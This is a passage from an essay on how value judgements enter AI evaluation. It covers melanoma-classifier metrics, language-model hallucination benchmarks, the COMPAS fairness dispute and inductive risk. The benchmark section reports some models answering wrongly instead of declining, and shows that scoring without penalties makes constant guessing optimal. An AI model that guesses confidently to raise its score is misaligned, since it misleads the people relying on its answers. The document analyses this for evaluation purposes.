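F1 is the version in which β is 1. In the melanoma example, A scores higher than B only when β is above about 6.8. Very few committees would see that this setting reflects a view about whether a missed melanoma is worse than 59 false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue more generally that because the effect of β isn't linear, a developer who knows her priorities will struggle to encode them, and an auditor will struggle to work them out afterwards.

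They prefer separate figures. With recall and precision side by side, a hospital can see that A misses fewer cancers and B wastes fewer appointments. Somebody still has to decide how much a shortfall in one matters compared with the other, but the hospital has the information to do it.

Averaging hides differences within each type of error too. If software labels a person's face as an animal, the average counts that error the same as labelling a cat as a dog. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vision system that fails to recognise a pedestrian. The failure is far more serious if the pedestrian is crossing the road than if she is on the pavement, but an average counts either one as a single error.

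Their survey suggests that this was normal practice in research. They read 200 papers from language and computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2021, and 195 of those papers evaluated a machine-learning model. The most common metrics largely did not distinguish between types of error. Papers seldom broke their results down, and only 26 reported error bars or a similar measure of variation.

Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had a reason to use simple averages over standard data. Someone who has invented a new learning algorithm wants to know whether it learns better than the old ones, and such an average may answer that well enough. The same metric becomes a problem when a hospital uses it to decide whether to adopt a product for patients.

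### Who is in the test set

The mix of people in a test can itself act as a weight. Suppose that A and B keep the same error rates, but the evaluator tests them on 10,000 people, half of whom have melanoma. A developer might well build such a set, because melanoma is rare and a small random sample would contain hardly any cases. On this set, A's accuracy is 92.5% and B's is 89.5%, so A now beats B on the same metric that previously ranked it last.

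At a specialist clinic where one person in ten has melanoma, A would find 150 more cancers than B but raise 810 more false alarms. A missed melanoma would need to be only 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm for A to be the better choice. A health service that plans to screen the general public therefore learns little from a product's overall accuracy on a specialist clinic's patients. In this respect, the right test population is a matter of fact once someone has said where the software will be used.

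Making a test represent everyone in that population is harder. Suppose five of the 100 melanomas in the original example are in people with dark skin. B could miss all five and still have an overall recall of 80% by finding 80 of the other 95. An evaluator who looked at those five patients separately would see a warning sign, but five cases are too few to estimate recall precisely. Missing all five is statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true recall of up to about 52%.

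Developers commonly try to protect small groups through stratified sampling, dividing the data so that each part contains the same proportion of, say, women or older patients. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain why this stops working when developers combine several characteristics. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 100 melanomas would average 2.5 per combination, and the rarest combinations would probably have none. Developers often balance each characteristic separately instead, so a test set can contain the correct shares of women and Black patients but almost no Black women.

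Patients' photographs also differ in ways that demographic tables don't record. The paper mentions photographs from different devices and moles that are unusually hard to classify. If a patient has several photographs, the developer may want to put them all in either the training data or the test data, so that the test measures performance on new patients. That makes it harder to balance the characteristics of the photographs.

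Error bars help only partly. In bootstrapping, the most common method, evaluators draw many new test sets at random from the existing data and measure how much the score varies. This gives a reasonable idea of how much the score depends on which patients happened to be sampled, but it can't show how the system would perform on patients whom nobody photographed.

A developer could recruit extra people from rare groups and then adjust for their overrepresentation when calculating the overall score. With a fixed budget, this makes the figures for those groups more reliable but the figure for everyone else less reliable. The developer can use statistics to work out how many patients each figure would need, but which groups should get their own reliable figure is partly a moral question. It has to be answered before the question of whether the groups' error rates ought to be equal comes up.

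### When a language model should admit ignorance

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can get a question right, get it wrong or decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models from many developers, measures all three. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including health, law and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives three main results for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, so it runs from −100 to 100. The third is the "hallucination rate":

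hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In autumn 2026, a different model led on each of the three metrics. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

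A model can also do very well overall while guessing often. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on an index that combines nine tests, and second for accuracy on AA-Omniscience. But the model's hallucination rate was 59%. This means it gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to get right, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

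The index's weights help explain Astra's high rank. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, 48 points lower than Astra's, but this gave it only 2.4 more points on the index. Astra more than made up the difference on other parts of the index. Artificial Analysis warns that the index may not suit every use.

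Two models from September show how much the penalty for a wrong answer matters. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon had 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 63% and 51%. For every 100 questions, those percentages imply roughly the following:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 63 | 50 |
| Wrong | 19 | 7.5 |
| Declined or partly answered | 18 | 42.5 |

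The published net scores were almost equal, 43 for Astra and 42 for Argon. This near-tie depends on a scoring rule in which each wrong answer cancels one right answer. Astra gets about 13 more questions right than Argon and 11.4 more wrong, so it scores higher only if a wrong answer cancels fewer than about 1.1 right ones. If a wrong answer cancels three right ones, Argon leads by about 27 to 6. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, Astra leads by about 13.

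Setting this cost also tells a model when to guess. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and a refusal earns nothing. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect to gain *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) by answering, which is positive only when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With *k* at 0, a model does best by always guessing. With *k* at 1, as in the net score, it does best by answering only when it is more than 50% sure, and with *k* at 9, only when it is more than 90% sure. A quiz player may be happy with the 50% threshold, but a nurse checking a dose would probably want one higher than 90%.

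Artificial Analysis itself sets different exchange rates in different places. Under the index's weights, the September figures give Argon 9.25 points and Astra 8.75, which reverses the order of their net scores. In a separate test of legal work, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, however good the rest is. At least within a single task, that rule is close to what someone who rejected all trade-offs would want. It is reasonable for lawyers, who could face sanctions for citing an invented case, but it would be ill-suited to brainstorming.

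The choice of questions also matters. Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October, removing questions that had become too easy, adding others and correcting some. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Argon a hallucination rate of 4% on the new version, compared with 15% a month earlier, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis says scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. A buyer with a 10% limit would have rejected Argon in September and accepted it in October.

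All this is compatible with conditional neutrality, since anyone can check the scores once the company has fixed the questions and the penalty. Because the company publishes accuracy and hallucination rates separately, and not just a single ranking, a reader who dislikes its penalty can substitute another, as in the calculation above.

### Metrics that are simply mistaken

An engineer might reply that much of this is just bad measurement. On this view, nobody with any training would use accuracy to choose a melanoma test, so we learn nothing about values from the fact that accuracy favours a useless system. Much of this reply is right. If photographs of the same patient appear in both the training and test data, the score may be too high, which is an error whatever one's values are.

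F1 also has a technical fault that doesn't depend on anyone's view of melanoma. One more missed melanoma lowers F1 about as much as 2.5 more false alarms near B's results, but about as much as 11.5 near A's. Someone with a settled view of how bad the two errors are has no reason to change it depending on the product. Hutchinson and colleagues similarly doubt that the F-score suits an evaluation meant to maximise benefit, because precision and recall are rates of different things.

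They have a different worry about AUROC, a popular measure of how well a system ranks real cases above others across all possible thresholds. A hospital will run the software at one threshold, so an average over all of them may be a poor guide to the results it will get. They recommend reporting precision and recall at several thresholds instead.

Sometimes one system is better in every respect that matters to anyone. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra as its top model, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% with no loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Anyone who penalizes wrong answers, however lightly or heavily, should prefer the newer model on that test.

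But accuracy is a mistaken metric for melanoma in a different way. It correctly measures the share of right answers, but it gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm, and almost everyone thinks a missed cancer is worse. An engineer who rejects accuracy for this reason is relying on a value judgement, though it is so widely shared that it doesn't feel like one. In the terms used earlier, the rejection is commonly acceptable but not value-free.

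Once the health service discards the mistaken metrics, it must still choose between A, which finds more cancers, and B, which raises far fewer false alarms. No technical objection rules out either. The break-even figure narrows the disagreement, because people don't have to agree on *w* to agree on the purchase. Someone who sets it at 100 and someone who sets it at 1,000, for example, will both choose A. People will disagree about the purchase only if their values of *w* fall on opposite sides of 59, as those of a cancer charity and the manager of an overbooked skin clinic might well do.

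## Fairness measures that cannot all be met

The melanoma software made two kinds of error, and the health service had to weigh one against the other. When a system judges people from different groups, it also matters who bears the errors. An agency cannot avoid arguments about this by buying only a system that passes every plausible test of equal treatment, because in most real cases no such system can exist. Researchers proved this impossibility in 2016, after a public dispute over software that American courts use to predict crime.

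### The COMPAS dispute

The software, COMPAS, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of committing another crime. It bases the score on a questionnaire that asks about things like past arrests, work, housing, drug use and friends, but not about race. Officials in many states consult it on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using it, according to *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a page from equivant, the company that now sells the tool.

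*Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) for the news organisation ProPublica, argued that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Their evidence came from Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor matters. They treated medium and high scores, meaning 5 or more, as predictions that the person would reoffend, because the developer's guide said that supervising agencies pay more attention to those scores.

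| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, score of 5 or more | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, score below 5 | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, score of 5 or more | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, score below 5 | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share who reoffended (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

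Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a score of 5 or more. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as high, the ratio of false positive rates grew to three to one.

The developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS was fair because a score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls this standard predictive parity, and the last row of the table largely supports Northpointe. A score of 5 or more was right 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white defendants. Other researchers checked each score separately and found that COMPAS was about equally well calibrated for the two groups, a test that the health-cost software failed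 when the outcome was illness.

Evidence could settle the factual part of the dispute. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing mistake had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's data. Correcting it lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, which also changes the precision figures. But the false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, so the correction did not affect ProPublica's main complaint.

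Ten years later, risk tools are used in sentencing and corrections throughout the United States, and much of the argument about them still rests on data from Broward County, Florida. Atkinson and Casagrande (2026), in *Efficiency vs. Equity*, reviewed 56 studies and found that 79% concluded that AI can or does contribute to biased risk assessment. They caution that this result relies heavily on a few real-world data sets, above all Broward's. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, report that judges often treat the scores as advice. They also say agencies have adopted such tools faster than anyone has developed shared standards for evaluating them, and they recommend that agencies set up reliable audits before expanding their use.

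### Why the measures conflict

ProPublica wanted equal error rates and Northpointe wanted equal precision. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a few lines of algebra why COMPAS could not have both. Take a group of N people, and let p be its base rate, so that pN of them will reoffend. If FNR is the false negative rate, the tool correctly flags

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

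people. Statisticians also call precision "positive predictive value", or PPV. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is

FP = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate, FPR, is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend. N cancels, leaving

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups whose base rates of reoffending are 0.5 and 0.3. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 47%, in the first group and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 20%, in the second. The tool has to flag a larger share of the first group to catch the same share of its reoffenders. Because 40% of flags are wrong in both groups, a larger share of the first group is wrongly flagged. Non-reoffenders also make up a smaller share of that group, which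 raises its false positive rate further.

An agency that dislikes this gap can close it, but only by opening another. With 1,000 people in each group, these are the options if the figures for the lower-rate group stay fixed:

| | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-rate group | 210 | 140 | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Higher-rate group, matching precision and false negatives | 350 | 233 | 47% | 30% | 60% |
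| Higher-rate group, matching precision and false positives | 150 | 100 | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Higher-rate group, matching both error rates | 350 | 100 | 20% | 30% | 78% |

All three measures can match across groups only if the base rates do, except in tools that never raise a false alarm or never catch anyone. The Broward figures fit the same formula. It gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 45%, for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523, or 23%, for white defendants.

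Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone picks a cut-off. They consider three conditions. Calibration within groups requires that, for example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 in either group reoffend. Balance for the positive class (here, reoffenders) requires that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who do not reoffend. They proved that a method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

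The reasoning is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let y be the average score of its reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only if y is 1 and x is 0, so the tool must give every reoffender the top score and everyone else the bottom one. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. These limits apply whether the scores come from a computer or a panel of human experts.

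*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) works out when calibrated scores can produce equal error rates at one chosen cut-off, and presents a method that achieved this for COMPAS. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns average scores rather than error rates at a single cut-off. But by Chouldechova's formula, the precision of the flags must then differ between the groups, as in the bottom row of the table above. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on how much one cares about precision.

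### Biddle on trade-offs

In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) uses tools like COMPAS as the main case and concludes that machine-learning systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions. He argues that their designers have to make trade-offs that reflect values, and that the results may fall more heavily on some people than on others.

The options illustrate his point because each burdens different people. Matching precision and false negatives across the groups puts the extra burden on members of the higher-rate group who would never have reoffended. Matching precision and false positives leaves 200 more reoffenders in that group unflagged, which harms their future victims. Matching both error rates means that officials flag people in the lower-rate group on weaker evidence. Even a designer who knew everything about both groups would have no reason to prefer one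 outcome until she had decided whose burden mattered more.

A designer may not have meant to make any such decision and may only have tried to produce the most accurate probabilities she could, but her tool will still produce unequal error rates when base rates differ, and a court that uses it will impose them on defendants. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that sends high-risk offenders to prison and spares low-risk ones. Among people who would not reoffend, the ratio between two groups' chances of prison would equal the ratio of their false positive rates, which is about 1.9 with the Broward figures.

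Anyone who chooses to equalise error rates also has to decide how finely to divide the groups before comparing them. A tool with equal error rates overall could still have unequal ones among first offenders. Chouldechova found that the racial gap in false positives persisted among people who faced only minor charges and had few previous offences.

### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it shows fair prediction to be impossible, because he thinks most of the conflicting measures are not requirements of fairness. He tests eleven measures on an imaginary case. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The algorithm ignores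 the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

Room A happens to have 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, each room gets 10 heads, so even the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
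| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fair and so harder to predict. It fails ten of the eleven measures, including equal false positives, equal false negatives and equal precision. It passes only calibration, since a label of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room. Hedden thinks it obvious that the algorithm treats nobody unfairly because of their room, and infers that none of the ten failed measures can be necessary for fairness. (The example also exposes a slip in Chouldechova's paper, which assumes that a calibrated score must have equal precision once someone applies a cut-off.)

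He accepts that unequal error rates can still be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can be used in an unfair decision or reflect an unjust society. In those cases, he suggests the remedy may lie outside the algorithm, for example in criminal justice reform or in different cut-offs for different groups.

*People are not coins* (2022) argues that predictions about people and predictions about coins differ morally and call for different standards of fairness. A coin is labelled with its own chance of landing heads, whereas a defendant's score depends on what other people with similar answers went on to do. David Gray Grant, in a reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. Someone from a poor neighbourhood who would never reoffend may have no way of showing it. Lazar and Stone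 argue that it is unfair to use a tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group because of past injustice if someone could reasonably improve it.

Hedden concedes that race, unlike a room number, has a history of oppression and affects how people's lives go, but he answers that one counterexample is enough to show that a measure is not necessary for fairness. This argument is sound against a rule meant to hold in every conceivable case. But a court needs a rule for the groups that come before it, and such a rule could be right for race in Florida even if it is wrong for Hedden's example of rooms and coins.

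Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that everyone belongs to many groups at once, and that a score calibrated for one pair of groups need not be calibrated for another. In the Broward data, ProPublica found that 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with the same rating did. The rating therefore meant different things for men and women, even though Northpointe defended it as meaning the same for Black and white defendants. Only a perfect tool could be calibrated for every possible group, so anyone who asks for calibration still has to say which groups matter.

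Which measure seems fair also depends on how officials use the score. If a high score leads to jail, a false positive harms the person scored. If it leads to drug treatment or job training that people want, those the tool missed have grounds for complaint. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that a lack of calibration is unfair in some cases and not in others, and that an argument from one example doesn't carry over to the rest.

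Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to satisfy both sides by revising their measures. He would match people who are alike in everything but race, and check precision and error rates among them. But if Black defendants have lower incomes partly because of how society treats Black people, matching on income may hide some of the unfairness that the comparison was meant to find. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a principle that makes the moral premise easier to see. They hold that people should have the same prospects if they are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. An auditor can apply this principle only after somebody has decided which features those are.

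### What the theorem forces

The impossibility results prove that an agency facing unequal base rates must accept inequality on at least one measure. They do not establish which measure is right, and Kleinberg and colleagues state that they make no recommendation. In earlier work, Hu and Ben Green objected to calling the result an impossibility of fairness, which they saw as "mistaking the map for the territory".

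Anyone can work out both Northpointe's measure and ProPublica's from the same eight counts, so the results do not show that the facts are in dispute. This supports IEEE's claim that good evidence lets people test a system against whatever definition of fairness they hold. The statement "The false positive rates of these two groups differ by less than five points" is conditionally neutral. But a certificate that simply called a tool fair would depend on choosing one measure over its rivals, and people with opposed views would not all accept that choice.

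If Hedden is right, only calibration has a claim to be a requirement, which makes the choice much easier than it first looked, but it would still be a value choice. He keeps calibration because without it the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups, which he thinks amounts to treating people differently because of their group. His critics know the same theorem and numbers but reject that account of fairness.

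Better data could reduce the conflict. The base rates in Broward are arrest rates. If police there arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, the true gap in offending is smaller than the recorded one. Warren and colleagues warn that tools relying on records of past arrests and charges tend to reproduce racial disparities. How much of the gap comes from policing is a factual question, though a hard one. But the conflict would disappear only if the true rates were equal or crime could be predicted perfectly.

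Michigan's prison service planned to begin testing a new way of classifying prisoners on 1 December 2026, using technology from the non-profit Recidiviz. A prisoner's classification affects how closely staff supervise him and which courses he can take. Officials expect the system to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but Cartwright (2026) notes in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that their announcement does not explain how they calculated the figure. The system could raise fewer false alarms or miss fewer attacks, and most of the improvement could be in predictions about one group of prisoners. If recorded rates of violence differ between groups, the prison service will have to accept a gap between them on some measure of fairness, and prisoners and staff can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which measure that is.

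## How much evidence is enough

Suppose a prison service has agreed on what its new software is for, which metric to judge it by and which measure of fairness matters most. In a trial, the software does well by all these standards. But the trial covered only a few hundred prisoners over a few months, so luck may explain part of the result, and someone has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. The best-known argument that moral values must enter into judgements of evidence is about this kind of decision.

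### Rudner's argument

Critics of value-free science had long pointed out that people need values to choose research problems, and that scientists have prejudices like everyone else. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought these arguments too weak. The value-free ideal already permits values in the choice of problems, and its defenders can call prejudice a failing that scientists should try to overcome. Rudner wanted to find a value judgement that even an ideal scientist would have to make as part of the work itself. His argument goes like this:

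1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists have to make value judgements as part of their job.

Two examples from factory quality control support the fourth step. If inspectors wrongly conclude that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, people may die. If they wrongly conclude that a batch of belt buckles is sound, some customers get bad buckles. Inspectors should therefore demand much stronger evidence about the drug, even if they use the same statistics for both. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable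 chain reaction, and why that degree of certainty had been enough for them.

Statisticians face the same choice when they set a significance level. Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A stricter level leads to fewer false discoveries but misses more real effects. Nothing in the data makes 5% the right level, and Rudner quotes a textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about it.

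Many scientists would deny that they weigh moral consequences when they use the 5% significance level. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, thinks some of them are right. A student may use that level only because a teacher said to, and a hospital technician may follow a lab's standard procedure without knowing the trade-offs behind it. Magnus argues that the result still reflects somebody's values, perhaps those of an institution or of experts who set the convention decades ago, and he borrows the term "value inertia" for this. An engineer who reports 95% confidence intervals because her software produces them by default inherits a view about acceptable error in the same way.

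The most famous objection to Rudner's first step is Richard Jeffrey's, that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people act on it. Whether or not that works for scientists, a body that certifies AI systems has to pass or fail them, and a hospital has to buy the software or not, so Rudner's first step is easier to defend for them than for a physicist. Brian MacGillivray rejected the whole argument as it applies to risk assessment. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) conceded that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but replied that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

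### Judgement calls in the data

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take moral risks well before they accept or reject a hypothesis, because they can make harmful errors when they choose a method, describe their data or interpret it. Her main case is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, published in 1978. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then counted their tumours. Regulators came to rely heavily on the study.

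Other pathologists later examined the same slides of the female rats' livers, one in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and a team of seven in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings produced different tumour counts. The team of seven used a new classification system meant to make such judgements clearer, but they still had trouble agreeing and decided by majority vote.

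A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will probably miss some cancers. Dioxin will then look safer than it is, and regulators may allow too much of it. Calling every borderline growth malignant will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and companies may have to pay for needless precautions. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 reading. Pathologists can often avoid favouring either side by reading slides without knowing which animals received the chemical. But in this study the two higher doses had visibly damaged the rats' livers, so an experienced pathologist could recognise those slides.

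The same problem can affect the test data for an AI system. A test set might contain 100 clear melanomas and 20 borderline growths, of which the software flags 90 and 8 respectively. Recall is 90% if the laboratory has labelled the borderline growths harmless, but 98 out of 120, or about 82%, if it has labelled them malignant. A hospital that requires 85% would buy the software in the first case and reject it in the second, and would probably never hear about the borderline growths. This makes it hard to keep values out of the evidence by leaving value choices to whoever acts on it. As Douglas notes, the people who make the public decision never hear about some of the risks.

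Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* describes a case in which people disagree about what the correct label is. Researchers studying racial bias in American police stops had records of each driver's race as the officer perceived it. They thought they might reduce errors by having someone else judge race from the driver's licence photograph. But an officer who discriminates by race acts on the race he perceives, and the driver may see her own race differently. In Sullivan's view, choosing which of these judgements counts as the truth involves social and political values.

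Douglas limits her claim in two ways. First, values may affect how much evidence someone demands, but they are never evidence themselves, so wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. Second, a scientist can ignore the consequences of error when there is almost no chance of error, or when an error would harm nobody outside the field. Douglas's example is research on beams of atoms. Few uses of AI that require certification are that harmless, but some claims about them are nearly certain. If a program flags 10,000 healthy people in a row, we can conclude that it raises too many alarms without relying on a theory of justice.

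### Turning costs into a threshold

Rudner did not say how much the required evidence should increase as a mistake gets worse, but a simple rule from decision theory does. Suppose that, given the evidence, a patient has probability *p* of having melanoma. Let C_FP measure how bad a false positive is and C_FN how bad a false negative is, and suppose correct decisions do no harm.

If the doctor flags the patient, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the alarm is false, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If she doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

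(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives

C_FP ≤ *p* × (C_FP + C_FN)

and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the threshold:

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

| How bad a miss is | Flag the patient if *p* is at least |
|---|---|
| One-ninth as bad as a false alarm | 90% |
| As bad as a false alarm | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

If ten patients each have a 10% chance of melanoma, flagging them all would, on average, find one melanoma and raise nine false alarms. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the benefit of finding the melanoma equals the harm of the false alarms, so 10% is the break-even point. The rule for when a language model should guess has the same form, with a wrong answer as the false positive and a withheld right answer as the false negative.

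Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that under this rule it can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. In his example, a bank has to approve or refuse a credit card payment. The bank gains $20 if it refuses a fraudulent payment and loses $20 if it refuses a legitimate one. If it approves the payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is legitimate. When the rule is extended to count the gains from correct decisions, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. The bank should therefore refuse some large payments that are very probably legitimate.

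The bank can work out most of these costs from its own accounts. A health service's accounts don't show how many needless biopsies are as bad as a late diagnosis. The rule doesn't make that judgement any easier, but it shows how much the decision to flag a patient depends on it. Two people can agree that a patient has a 5% chance of melanoma and still disagree about whether to flag her, if one thinks a missed melanoma is 9 times as bad as a needless biopsy and the other thinks it is 99 times as bad.

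### Costs inside the software

A hospital can usually change a threshold after it buys the software, but the penalties for errors used in training are harder to change because they shape the software itself. To build a classifier, developers give a learning program many past cases with known answers. The program adjusts its internal settings to minimise the total penalty for wrong answers, without fitting the past cases so closely that it does badly on new ones. Developers can give every error the same penalty, or use a table called a cost matrix to penalise some errors more than others.

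Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that this brings inductive risk into the building of the software. His example is a bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. If the bank cares more about security than growth, its developers should penalise accepting a bad borrower more than rejecting a good one. A bolder bank would want the reverse, so the two banks could build different software from the same data. The developers can't determine the penalties from the data, so Karaca concludes that they have to make a social value judgement, based on how much risk the software's users are willing to take.

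Developers who never compare how bad the two errors are still end up with a cost ratio. Elkan explains that standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, which amounts to setting the threshold at 50% and treating the two errors as equally bad. Developers who drop training cases only to "balance" the data may also change the ratio without meaning to. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, explain that keeping all the cancer cases but only one in nine of the healthy ones is equivalent, in theory, to treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

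They also mention that when nobody knows the costs, one can set them according to how rare each kind of case is. In the earlier melanoma example, this gives the same ratio as balanced accuracy, 99 false alarms to a miss. But the rarity of a disease has nothing to do with how much harm it does. A mild rash that affected one person in 100 would get the same ratio as melanoma.

Elkan recommends that developers leave the training data as it is, have the software estimate probabilities, and apply the costs afterwards. His reasons are technical, since he found that rebalancing the data has little effect on some standard learning methods. But his approach also makes the value judgement easier to see and change, because the costs appear in a single threshold. It works only if the probabilities are accurate, which is an empirical question.

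Karaca argues that once developers have chosen the test data and the metric, measuring how well the software fits the data is free of social values, because it involves only comparing the software's answers with the correct ones. Deciding whether the fit is good enough for a given use does depend on values. This position is a form of conditional neutrality. He also regards the choice between metrics such as F1 and accuracy as purely epistemic, which is harder to accept, because each metric determines how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm.

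Karaca's account has another gap. It refers to the values of the software's users, and in his example the user is the bank. An applicant whom the bank wrongly rejects may lose the chance to buy a home, but the bank's cost matrix may include only the interest the bank would have earned. Developers could follow Karaca's advice and consult their clients carefully without anyone asking the applicants how errors affect them.

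### An "appropriate level of accuracy"

Rudner's argument also applies to the decision to accept a whole system. Sullivan compares two programs trained in roughly the same way on labelled photographs. One distinguishes melanomas from healthy moles. The other's makers said it could identify a person's sexual orientation from their face, and offered it as support for a theory about the origins of sexual orientation. Sullivan argues that we should demand much more evidence before accepting that the second program has found something true. People have used claims about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination in much of the world.

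Doctors already had good reasons to think that a mole's appearance reveals cancer, whereas the link between faces and sexual orientation was scientifically controversial. So even someone indifferent to discrimination should have been more sceptical of the program that inferred sexual orientation from faces. The moral stakes are a reason to ask for still more evidence.

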